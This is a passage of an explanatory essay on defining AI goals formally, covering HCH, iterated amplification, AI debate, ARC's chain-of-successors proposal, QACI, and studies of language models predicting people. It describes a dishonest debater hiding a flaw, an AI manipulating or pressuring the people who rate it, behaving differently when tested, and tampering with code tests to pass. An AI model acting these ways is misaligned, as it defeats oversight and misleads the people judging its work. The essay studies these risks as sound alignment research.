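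The numbers in the example also don't reflect that option A is irreversible, while an AI that chooses option B can usually change its mind. Suppose the AI protects people for a while, learns more, and switches to option A if it finds that people don't matter under U. If the delay lowers the achievable U by only 3%, option B scores 0.97 instead of 0.8 in that case. The AI should then protect people whenever p is above about 0.04, so even the AI with a p of 0.1 would protect them. This caution requires little knowledge of human values. The AI has to recognize that it might learn more later and that destroyed things are hard to restore. It also has to think that people are at least 4% likely to matter, and an AI that has never connected the recording with the creatures around it might put the probability lower.

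An AI might become able to seize a planet before it can understand what a hypothetical person would want done with it. Christiano later described this as a basic concern about the 2012 definition, because it wasn't clear to him that an AI capable of acquiring power could reason about such an abstract definition of utility. When he and his colleagues returned to the idea in 2021, they tried to define utility through questions that such an AI should find easy to answer.

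## Definitions rewritten so that an AI can estimate them

An AI with the 2012 goal has to form beliefs about one enormous computation, and it has nothing very similar to practise on. In Christiano's later work, the AI still defers to human deliberation, but the deliberation consists of short episodes, such as a person spending a day on a question. An AI can observe real people in these episodes and learn to predict what they do.

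### A tree of people answering questions

Christiano published the first of these definitions, *Humans consulting HCH*, in January 2016. He imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer the same question if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name is an acronym that contains itself, and the definition has the same form:

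```
HCH(question):
    Hugh reads the question
    he may call HCH on other questions and read the answers
    return what Hugh writes
```

On the AXRP podcast in 2021, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described HCH as one model of a good answer, namely what a person would say if they thought longer and had more resources.

Suppose somebody asks Hugh whether an AI should build a water plant beside a river, and attaches a survey of the area. Hugh can split the question into two, and the copies who receive those can split them again:

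```
Should the AI build the water plant?
    Would the farms downstream run short in the dry season?
        How much water does the river carry each month?    100 units
        How much would the plant take each month?           40 units
        How much do the farms need each month?              70 units
        answer: yes, by 10 units a month
    Could stored water prevent the shortage?
        How much could the plant store beforehand?          60 units
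        How many months does the dry season last?            3
        answer: yes, storage supplies 20 units a month, so the
                plant takes 20 from the river and leaves 80
    answer: build it, and fill the tanks before each dry season
```

This takes eight copies of Hugh, and each only has to look up a number or combine a few short answers, so nobody has to found a civilisation or stay sane for a thousand years. QACI also divides the deliberation into short intervals, but it passes notes along a chain instead of branching as HCH does.

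Large trees could in principle do much more. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a reader asked what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years of thought. One participant guessed that it could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along references to long documents, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Whoever works on the hard part of the problem has to understand it within that day, however many helpers they have.

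The definition can also fail to pick out a single answer. If every copy of Hugh passes the question on unchanged, nobody ever works on it. Another reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into writing the same thing. If the machine gives this answer, Hugh repeats it, so the machine has imitated him perfectly and satisfies the definition. Participants agreed that HCH has a unique value only if every line of questions eventually ends. A fixed number of levels guarantees this, because the people at the bottom have no machine, but it also limits how far the tree can break down a problem.

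### Approaching the tree by training

As an exact definition, HCH has much the same problems as U. The designers need data that specify Hugh, and an AI has to estimate the output of a tree that nobody can run. Christiano therefore also described versions that someone could build. In one of them, P is a prediction algorithm, and HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P only has to predict one person who has read a few answers, rather than the whole tree. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to be less accurate than P's direct prediction of HCH, but easier to implement.

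A comment below *Humans consulting HCH* describes how training could approach this target in rounds. Roughly, it works like this:

```
X0 = a model trained to predict Hugh's answers when he works alone
X1 = a model trained to predict Hugh's answers when he can consult X0
X2 = a model trained to predict Hugh's answers when he can consult X1
...
```

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei developed a training method of this kind, called iterated amplification, in 2018. A person works with several copies of the current model, and the model then learns from the team instead of from the person alone. In the water example, X0 learns to find numbers in surveys. With X0's help, Hugh can quickly work out whether the farms would run short, and X1 learns to answer that question directly. Hugh can then use X1 to decide about the plant.

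Unlike U, this definition lets the model get feedback. The trainers can have Hugh and X0 answer a question together, then correct X1 if it predicted a different answer. But reaching HCHᴾ exactly would take infinitely many rounds, and each round can copy the mistakes of the one before. If a conclusion depends on a hundred small answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only about 37% of the time, so Hugh has to spend some effort checking.

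Even without mistakes, the result might not resemble long reflection. One sceptic saw no reason to expect a tree of brief consultations to do anything remotely like what one person does by thinking for a long time. A defender replied that the resemblance doesn't have to be exact, as long as a large team of non-experts can be capable enough together. Christiano suspected that HCHᴾ would be less capable than the predictor inside it. He also noted that a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

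### How a slow judge can check a fast computation

Somebody has to answer every question in the tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to check a large argument by looking at only a small part of it. Two AIs argue before a human judge, and training rewards whichever wins.

Suppose Alice claims that a program with a million steps outputs 7, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to state what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They keep halving the disputed part, and after 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check. Each extra round doubles the length of program they can handle, so 300 rounds are enough for a program of 2^300 steps, far more than any physical computer could run.

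Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question. They prove that perfectly played debates with polynomially many steps can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

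Alice could defend the whole water tree in the same way. She states every answer, and Bob challenges the one he thinks is wrong, such as the figure for the farms. The judge looks up that figure in the survey and can ignore the other branches. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this narrowing to factored cognition, in which a person splits a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable time. An AI trained on such debates has to estimate which claims will survive a challenge. This is much easier to learn about than what an imaginary civilisation would decide.

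But Bob can choose the right half only if he knows what the memory should contain. The original theory gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption for some problems. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than the computation requires, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is.

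They also cover judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to decide whether each study has a methodological flaw. It might estimate that three quarters of people would see a flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them see a flaw. The number of ratings depends on K, a measure of how strongly small shifts in individual judgements can affect the final answer. A constant number of ratings can still be large. With K equal to 1, the published formula calls for about 20 million. The formula's constants were presumably chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far fewer ratings.

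The more serious limitation is that a human must in principle be able to check the full record, even though nobody reads all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AIs may do computations that have no record of manageable length. A deliberation with unlimited computing power would surely be one of these. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and they leave open what happens when that judgement is wrong.

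### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The debaters could avoid writing everything down by expanding only the disputed parts, as in the original scheme, but a dishonest debater could then exploit what Barnes called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test which shows that x is not prime, so he knows at least one of her claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so he can't tell which one. If he challenges an interval at random, he will probably pick one with no factor in it and lose the debate.

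This also happened in earlier experiments on debate, without anyone intending it. An AI might similarly give a thousand reasons why people would approve of its plan after long reflection. The judge could have good grounds to think that one of them is wrong and still have no way to tell which one.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides the problem into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong.

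For example, suppose a single round has ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 from the same bet every time, so she does better with an honest argument than with an obfuscated one.

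The full protocol repeats this over many rounds, with larger rewards in later ones, and a human judges the last claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a limited amount of extra computation, Bob can avoid losing on average to a dishonest Alice. The extra computation grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide problems into only a few parts at a time.

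An honest Alice can win only if she knows the correct answer to every smaller claim that her argument could lead to and the argument is stable. Stability means that small errors in the probabilities of the claims can't change the conclusion by much. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ (rho) is the stability parameter.

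The ten claims are not very stable if Alice needs all of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false, which makes her conclusion certainly false, while his estimate for each claim is off by only 0.1. Here ρ is 10. In the paper's example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective, a sixth of all studies could turn out to be worthless without changing the majority verdict, and ρ is 4. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so ten rounds require about a million debates when ρ is 4 and ten billion when it is 10.

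If Alice has no stable argument, the judge rejects her claim even when it is true. This failure is safe, but it could rule out many claims about reflection. If a different first morning could reverse the result of a long deliberation, an argument about that result depends on many small steps all being right. The guarantee also holds only on average, so any single verdict may be wrong.

The theory is still changing. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error that the original definition of stability had caused in the main theorem. That month, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) described efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult a source of outside judgements.

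### A chain of people in real futures

HCH and debate are ways of getting good answers, but they don't specify what an AI should pursue over decades. Christiano returned to that question at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation he founded. ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about getting an AI to say honestly what it expects to happen, including anything cameras would miss. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues assume this problem is solved and sketch how to use the AI's answers to define a utility function.

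The AI in the sketch only has to answer questions that people already understand, such as whether Alice has eaten, whether she is healthy, and whether someone has replaced her with a double. Nobody asks it whether a future is good, because that might depend on concepts people don't have yet. In outline, the definition looks like this:

```
H0 = Alice today

repeat for a long time:
    consider the people in all the futures the AI is considering
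    H(t+1) = the person H(t) would most like to decide next

choose the action that the AI predicts the last person would like best
```

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock Alice's door tonight. It predicts that tomorrow's Alice will have eaten all her meals if it locks the door and missed one if it doesn't. Alice asks about both versions and prefers to hand over to the one who has eaten, without trying to work out how the choice will affect the next century. The AI then predicts which version of herself tomorrow's Alice would choose for the day after, and so on.

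Alice can delegate to somebody else if she is about to die or thinks that person is wiser. Over the years, the people in the chain learn more, and some of them may settle questions that Alice couldn't state, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. The last person in the chain, whom the report calls Hlimit, can judge the far future. The AI can ask only the first person directly, so it has to predict everyone else's choices.

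Small mistakes could add up along the chain, a risk Christiano and colleagues regard as essentially inevitable. People already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they rely on the same kind of succession to reach good conclusions eventually. If our future selves can't solve a problem with all the tools they might build, Christiano and colleagues don't expect anyone else to solve it.

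The AI doesn't have to know in any detail what Hlimit will want. It can keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use them. An AI that wanted power for itself would already have to reason about resources that its future copies would use to gain more resources. The friendly AI has to reason about a similar sequence, plus only what people want from one day to the next. This argument assumes that keeping people safe doesn't interfere much with gaining influence, and that it is acceptable for AIs to wait while people make up their minds.

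### Changes that Alice wouldn't notice

Alice can tell whether tomorrow's version of her has eaten, but not whether somebody has subtly changed her values. In the report's example, a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer leads her to devote herself to making paperclips five years later, though nothing looks wrong at any step.

The proposed remedy is to compare this history with others that would have looked equally good to Alice in advance. She has no strong preference about which advertisement she sees. If only one advertisement in a thousand makes her value paperclips, the AI can treat that version of her as an exception, even if it can't explain how the advertisement worked.

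However, some rare histories are uncorrupted. For example, humans reason well in the atmosphere they evolved in, but if most of the atmospheres the AI considers would slowly drive them mad, the same averaging would treat sanity as the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions close to those that people are adapted to, which means the AI must also be right about what those conditions are.

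The AI might also manipulate people into being satisfied instead of gaining resources for them. To prevent this, the definition separates the people who judge a future from the people who live in it, so making the inhabitants easier to please doesn't raise the score.

### Why Christiano left the 2012 version

When Wei Dai asked what was wrong with the 2012 definition, Christiano said his basic concern, which he credited to Dai, was that an AI might gain power before it could reason about the goal. A smaller concern was that the hypothetical people in the definition live in conditions very unlike ours, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The 2021 version relies on easy predictions about people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make. Its people also live in the real world, with an AI to protect them.

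He also had a technical reason. To estimate the 2012 goal, an AI has to connect a mathematical object with the physical history behind it, as it must in Wei Dai's example of the hashed recording. Christiano didn't expect realistic methods of eliciting knowledge to produce answers about this connection. He thought people would have to work it out themselves, with AI help, and that designers might then go further and define the goal in terms of how those people reason.

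Wei Dai doubted that the new predictions would be easy. At each step, the chain moves to a favourite future, which may be unlikely. If every favourite had a one in two chance of happening, the future at the end of a 30-step chain would have a probability of about one in a billion. An AI can seek power by predicting only likely futures, so it might know very little about the people in such an unfamiliar world.

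Christiano replied that he imagined delegating to people very similar to those who will really exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. He was wary of very alien people because they would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. He also expected the AI to reason about future people abstractly, without predicting anything specific they would say. Delegating to realistic people would keep the chain close to likely futures, but it would give Alice less freedom to choose successors much wiser than she is.

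Wei Dai also asked how Hlimit could advise Alice, since Hlimit would be busy with their own life. The AI could imagine copying Hlimit into a virtual room and explaining Alice's situation, but the copy would then know, as in the 2012 definition, that it wasn't in the real world.

Christiano preferred to ask each person only what they want for their own future. Suppose in one future the AI has gathered resources for decades, and in another it hasn't. In both, the last person asks it to restore a ruined ocean. It can do so only in the first, which gives it a reason to start gathering resources today. The last person never has to judge the past or know that the AI is comparing futures.

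Christiano conceded that the strong form of this idea doesn't work. A person who has become wiser may realise that something in their past was bad. If they say so, the AI will choose a different history and they will never exist, so they might keep quiet. People might also look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then have little incentive to gather resources, since the people in a poor future would defend it anyway. Christiano didn't see how to restore the incentive without giving up the separation that guards against manipulation. He still thought many other ways of defining values had worse versions of this problem, and that some only appeared to avoid it because they were vague about what values are.

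### What comes back into the definition

Each change makes the AI's predictions easier by tying them to people it can observe or to futures it already has to think about. These then have to become part of the definition, or of the training process that replaces it:

| Proposal | What has to refer to the real world | What the AI has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | A recording of one person | The result of an unlimited deliberation by simulated people |
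| QACI | Several files, and their places in a model of the universe | What a person would have answered over a chain of weeks that never happened |
| HCH as an exact definition | Data that specify Hugh | The answer of a tree of copies that nobody can run |
| Iterated amplification | Hugh himself, who works with each new model | What Hugh will say with the current model's help |
| Debate | A human judge, and evidence the judge can check | Which claims will survive a challenge |
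| The 2021 chain | Real people, whether they are safe, and whether they are who they seem to be | What people want from day to day, and how to stay able to help them |

The easier targets bring back the designer's original dilemma. Iterated amplification and debate train an AI on what a person writes or decides, which is a kind of sensor reading. An AI could corrupt that reading by misleading or pressuring the person, but it can't change the output of a mathematical function. The 2021 chain refers to Alice herself, not to a picture of her, so it depends on finding her in the AI's model of the world, however that model changes.

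Finding Alice should still be easier than finding diamond. Christiano and colleagues point out that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI never needs the right answer in borderline cases. The AI can also use an object's history to identify it. A strawberry that a machine assembled atom by atom may not count as a strawberry, but one that grew on a plant descended from ordinary plants clearly does, and the AI can trace that ancestry back to a time before any AI had changed the world. It could similarly check whether the Alice on camera is the continuation of yesterday's Alice.

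All of this depends on the AI answering honestly. If it described a convincing double as Alice, the chain could pass to the double and then to whomever the double chose. The 2021 report doesn't solve this problem. It gives counterexamples to each of the simpler training methods it examines, and it doesn't work out the methods it describes as more promising.

ARC could also use honest answers without a chain. According to a reply on the forum page *how is arc planning to use elk*, ARC hoped to train AIs to propose actions that people like, after eliciting whatever people need to know to judge the consequences. The AI would then only have to estimate how well-informed people today would react. A commenter objected that people have some wishes they would rather not have, and that a few people truly want to hurt others to get ahead. Knowing an action's consequences doesn't remove such wishes,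 and without the chain, the people in the definition have no time to outgrow them.

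## What present AI systems could do with such a goal

Each of these proposals eventually requires an AI to predict people. In 2012, Wei Dai doubted that an early AI would have a usable model of a person, and nobody could test this at the time. Researchers can now measure how well language models predict what particular people say and do. They know much less about whether anyone could make a mathematical expression the goal of such a system.

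### Predicting what a person would say today

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate 1,052 individual American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, to measure how consistent their answers were. The researchers then put each person's interview or survey answers into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the one in the original version.

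The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The researchers withheld the person's answer to each question they tested:

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
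| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and adding demographic facts improves this by almost nothing. The interview and surveys together close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. Some of this improvement is closer to looking up answers than to understanding someone. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

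The extra information did not improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.28 from always predicting the sample's average choice. The simulated players chose the most profitable option more often than real people do. This mistake could matter even if deliberation makes people more rational, because a generous person may still be generous after a year of reflection, and a model that predicted selfish choices would then misrepresent their values.

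High percentages in this field can be misleading. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 version of the interview study reported that its simulations reached 85% of participants' own consistency. By the same calculation, the best simulation in the table now reaches 92%, but always guessing the most common answer reaches 75%.

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test of "digital twins", which are language models supplied with detailed information about one person. Each twin had that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms or their willingness to share an article. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer, with 1 as a perfect score. The twins averaged 0.748 and random answers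 averaged 0.629, but the same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. Nearly nine tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers therefore came from predicting how people answer in general.

The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart than simulations based only on demographic facts. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between the simulated answers and people's real answers, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.20 for the twins and 0.15 for the demographic simulations.

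Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because they used a newer model, but their questions also mattered. Their survey covered opinions about politics and religion, which people often mention in interviews, whereas Peng and colleagues' studies presented many unfamiliar situations. A person deliberating inside U would face situations much less familiar than those.

### Predicting what a person would do

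*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. They further trained an existing language model on the choices of nine-tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices the test participants made, compared with 56% for the same language model before the extra training and 57% for specialised models from psychology.

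In most of these tests, Centaur was given a participant's real choices up to that point and predicted the next one. Simulating a deliberation would be harder, because after the first few entries the model would have only its own predictions to build on. Binz and colleagues tried a version of this by running Centaur alone through three kinds of experiment. In one gambling task it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In another experiment it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among human players. These results are encouraging, but a model can match the mixture in a population without being able to predict which strategy Alice would use.

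*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and could in principle fit data that have nothing to do with minds. Christiano's 2012 definition doesn't require H to work like a brain, so this alone isn't an objection. But if a model has learned regularities in people's choices and not what produces them, there is less reason to trust it in conditions outside its training data.

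Binz and a larger group later assembled data from 208,021 participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), they compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to be useful assistants. The assistants were consistently worse at predicting people's responses, and the gap was wider in newer models. So the systems that designers would most naturally ask to pursue U may be poorer models of people than the base models they were built from. The group also found that adding a participant's age, education, diagnosis and questionnaire results hardly changed the accuracy of individual predictions. But this was much less information than a two-hour interview provides, and many of the tasks measured skills, such as recognising words, that are hard to predict from such facts.

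Training on data about people can recover some of this accuracy. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Chiron, on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results. They tested how well it predicted individuals' answers in 29 areas, some of which they had left out of the prediction training. Three leading general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had mean accuracies of 0.393 to 0.418. Chiron's was 0.504, which is a substantial improvement, but it was still wrong about half the time.

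A U-maximizer also has to turn its predictions into a consistent ranking of actions. Suppose a model estimates that Alice would pay $8 for a mug and $5 for a pen. It should then estimate that she would pay $3 to exchange the pen for the mug. If it estimates $5 instead, no single utility function fits its answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models for such conflicts and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise their judgements. People are inconsistent too, but an AI with this fault might choose a different action depending on how it phrased the question to itself.

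These results answer part of the 2012 doubt. Present systems have a model of people good enough to predict that nearly everybody would condemn torture, and they can make some predictions about individuals. But they learned this from human writing, while Wei Dai was asking whether an AI could extract a person from raw scanner data. A present system could use its knowledge of Alice to estimate U only if it also accepted that the bits in the formula came from her, and his example of a hashed recording was meant to break that connection.

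### Predicting where reflection would lead

None of these studies measures what people conclude after long reflection, and no experiment could supply the result of a deliberation lasting thousands of years. Researchers can, however, measure shorter deliberations. In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it had studied the arguments, and after a three-day discussion.

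Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used six language models to simulate this panel. For each model, they created 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents read summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six. Among real panel members who chose a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after the information stage and was 59.2% after the discussion. In the simulated panels, initial support was between 29% and 89%, and after the debate all six panels had a majority for halting construction.

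The discussion seems to have contributed little to this. When the researchers ran the same agents without letting them see one another's contributions, opinions moved to positions similar to those reached with discussion. When asked directly, the models also correctly identified the real panel's recommendation to resume construction, but replacing the plant's name with an invented one didn't bring the results meaningfully closer to the real panel's.

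Another of Jang and colleagues' experiments is relevant to QACI, in which a person reads notes from an earlier week and continues the work. The researchers gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied the supposed source. When they presented the argument as something the agent itself had said earlier, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. A real person would presumably read their own notes more critically. If an AI used such agents to estimate the result of a long chain of weeks, one mistaken note could change all the work that followed.

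This study has important limits as a test of predicting Alice. The agents knew only five facts about each respondent, and their debate was much thinner than the real session, which included experts and moderators. Jang and colleagues also had to compare percentages for the whole panel, because the organisers hadn't released individual answers from the later surveys. Those percentages can stay the same even when many people change their minds, for example if ten people in a hundred switch from yes to no and ten others switch from no to yes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found similar movement in three other large deliberative polls, where participants changed places relative to one another instead of simply moving in the same direction.

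In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), four language models predicted how far a person's belief would shift after talking to an AI. Their predictions correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46, accounting for roughly 14% to 21% of the variation. Adding information about people's demographics and personalities did not consistently improve the predictions. The models could read the conversation before predicting its effect, whereas an AI estimating U would also have to predict what the people in the deliberation say to one another.

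More tests of this kind should be possible, since researchers already record how people's opinions change during reflection. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave their opinions at the start, after reflection, and after a group discussion. Their views shifted by almost the same total amount whether or not an AI had guided the reflection. Researchers could test how accurately a predictor forecasts each participant's final opinion from the first one. They could then repeat the experiment over a week or a month to measure how quickly accuracy falls as people have longer to think.

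A model that predicted short deliberations well might still fail on long ones. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs can change as they read or discuss more material. When the researchers used relevant facts to persuade GPT-5, its stated belief shifted in 72.7% of cases. A model that plays Alice through a long deliberation has to read a growing record of it, so its version of Alice might change her mind because of how the model handles long texts, even if the real Alice would not.

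### What mathematical skill adds

Skill at mathematics may not make an AI good at estimating U, even though U is a mathematical object. AI systems have improved enormously at mathematics, but the problems that researchers test them on have structure that a solver can exploit. Each has an answer that its author knows and that a good argument can reach without trying every possibility. These problems resemble the sum of 1/n², which a few lines of algebra can bound. Nobody designed the deliberation in U to have a short solution. Its result depends on the accumulated details of one person's mind, and nobody has an answer to check a guess against.

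Mathematical skill could still help with some parts of the definition. An AI might prove that T always responds under a certain time limit, or work out which actions a proposed scoring program would reward. But it would need evidence about Alice to establish that she values honesty, because it could not prove this from the axioms of arithmetic.

### Orthogonal's plan for an AI with a formal goal

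Even if an AI could estimate U well enough, its designers would still have to make it pursue a high U. Orthogonal, the group behind QACI, planned to do this with a new kind of AI that takes a goal written as a mathematical expression and returns actions that pursue it. The expression should be good enough that a reasoner with unlimited computing power would act well when given it as a goal. The designers would then build an AI with limited computing power whose approximations are close enough to produce satisfactory actions.

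Orthogonal did not expect to give an AI such a goal by adjusting present systems, because it thought they barely had goals in the relevant sense. It wanted a goal that becomes safe once an AI is capable enough and remains safe however much the AI improves itself. The designers would have to make sure the AI was already that capable when they switched it on. An AI that started out less capable could go through the destructive phase that one critic of Christiano's definition feared.

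One reader wanted a method that designers could try at low capability and strengthen gradually. Orthogonal replied that QACI now scores actions instead of worlds, so a weaker system could choose a modest action, such as writing advice that people can read. But a weaker system would be worse at estimating the scores, and the form of the goal alone doesn't give it a reason to choose the modest action.

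Another reader doubted that anyone could reduce morality to a formula, since people recognise right and wrong through fuzzy judgements that have no simple description. This is a good objection to writing values out directly, but a weaker one to QACI, because its formula only has to locate a person who can make such judgements.

Leake and Persson believed their 2023 mathematics filled in most of the critical details. Orthogonal's index of the project, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, has a section on how a formally aligned AI would run over time. As of autumn 2026, however, there seems to be no public design for an AI that could take QACI as its input, and no public revision of the mathematics from 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that the work has stopped. When Leake founded Orthogonal, she said it would be cautious about publishing ideas that might speed up AI development,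 and that unlisted posts were a reasonable default.

### Why a trained model has no place to put the formula

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers adjust these numbers first so that the network predicts text, and then so that its outputs score well with human raters or automatic checks. Neither stage includes a step where they enter a goal directly. They can paste the definition of U into the model's instructions, but the model processes it as text, like any other request. Training determines how the model responds to that text, including whether it pursues U at all.

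The designers could instead try to use U as the training score. Training requires a score after every attempt, but nobody can compute U. The designers would have to use something available in its place, perhaps a rater's guess about what the deliberation would conclude, and the network would learn from that.

They might also hope to teach the general skill of pursuing formulas. Suppose they give a model millions of short programs, each of which assigns a score to every available action, and reward it for choosing the action with the highest score. They can run these programs, so they can check every choice. After training, they give it a program like QACI that nobody can run. What the model does next depends on what it learned to aim at:

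| What the model learned to aim at | With a program the designers can run | With a program nobody can run |
|---|---|---|
| The program's mathematical output | Chooses the best action | Tries to estimate the true output |
| The score that the checking software will record | Chooses the same action | Pursues whatever gets recorded as the score |
| What people expect the program to output | Usually chooses the same action | Pursues people's guesses about the output |

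As long as the checks are accurate and people's expectations are right, the training scores cannot distinguish a network that aims at the program's mathematical output from one that aims at a record of that output or an opinion about it. The designers know exactly what the formula means, but they also need the network's concept of "the output of this program" to refer to the mathematical output. The diamond maximiser has the same problem with its concept of diamond.

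One critic of Orthogonal's plan argued that an AI's understanding of mathematics could itself drift, and noted that philosophers still disagree about the foundations of mathematics. Those disagreements hardly affect what a simple program prints, so the greater danger seems to be that the network's behaviour was never tied to the program's output.

A goal defined by a program is at least easier to test than a goal about diamond. The designers could put a false score in the checking software's records, let the model see it, and observe whether the model follows the program or the records. If it followed the program in thousands of varied tests, they would have some evidence that it had learned the right concept. But the tests could only use programs short enough to run, and a model that recognised it was being tested might behave differently elsewhere.

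Developers have already seen behaviour that resembles the second aim. Models asked to write code that passes automatic tests have sometimes tampered with the tests, or written code that works only for the tested cases, instead of solving the problem. A model may do this only when it can't find a legitimate solution, so a model with a mathematical goal wouldn't necessarily do the same. But designers have reason to check whether a system asked to maximise U is working on U or on their measure of its progress.

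### Uses that remain for a formal goal

Other kinds of AI might have a more natural place for a formula. Some researchers expect future systems to work more like brains, with learning algorithms guided by a built-in reward function. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* describes a research programme based on the view that such systems will have explicit reward functions, and that alignment will depend critically on how those functions are designed. Designers would then have to write a reward function down, but they still couldn't insert U directly, because a reward function has to return a value while the system is running. The system could also learn motives that differ from the reward it was trained on.

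A planning program that compares possible actions and picks the one with the highest score is a closer match. The designers could define the score as expected U and use a separate component to estimate it. If that component were a trained network, they would still have to make sure it estimated U and not people's opinions of U, but they could examine and replace it without retraining the planner.

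For a language model, the formula may have little advantage over plain English. The model can use what it has learned about people to interpret an instruction to act as Alice would want after long reflection, but it couldn't interpret a terabyte of scanner data without an explanation. The formula was supposed to keep its meaning however much the AI's model of the world changed, and it loses that protection if the AI has to interpret it as text.

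A formal definition can still help people judge such an instruction. "After long reflection" leaves open how long Alice reflects, who advises her, what she can look up and who decides when she has finished. Two developers could give their models the same sentence and mean very different things by it. Anyone who writes out the full procedure has to answer these questions, and others can then see the answers and object to them.

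Developers could also test the beginning of the procedure by asking a model what Alice would conclude about a difficult question after a day with good books and advisers, then giving the real Alice that day and comparing the answers. If the model often predicted her conclusions incorrectly, nobody should rely on its estimate of what she would think after a thousand years.
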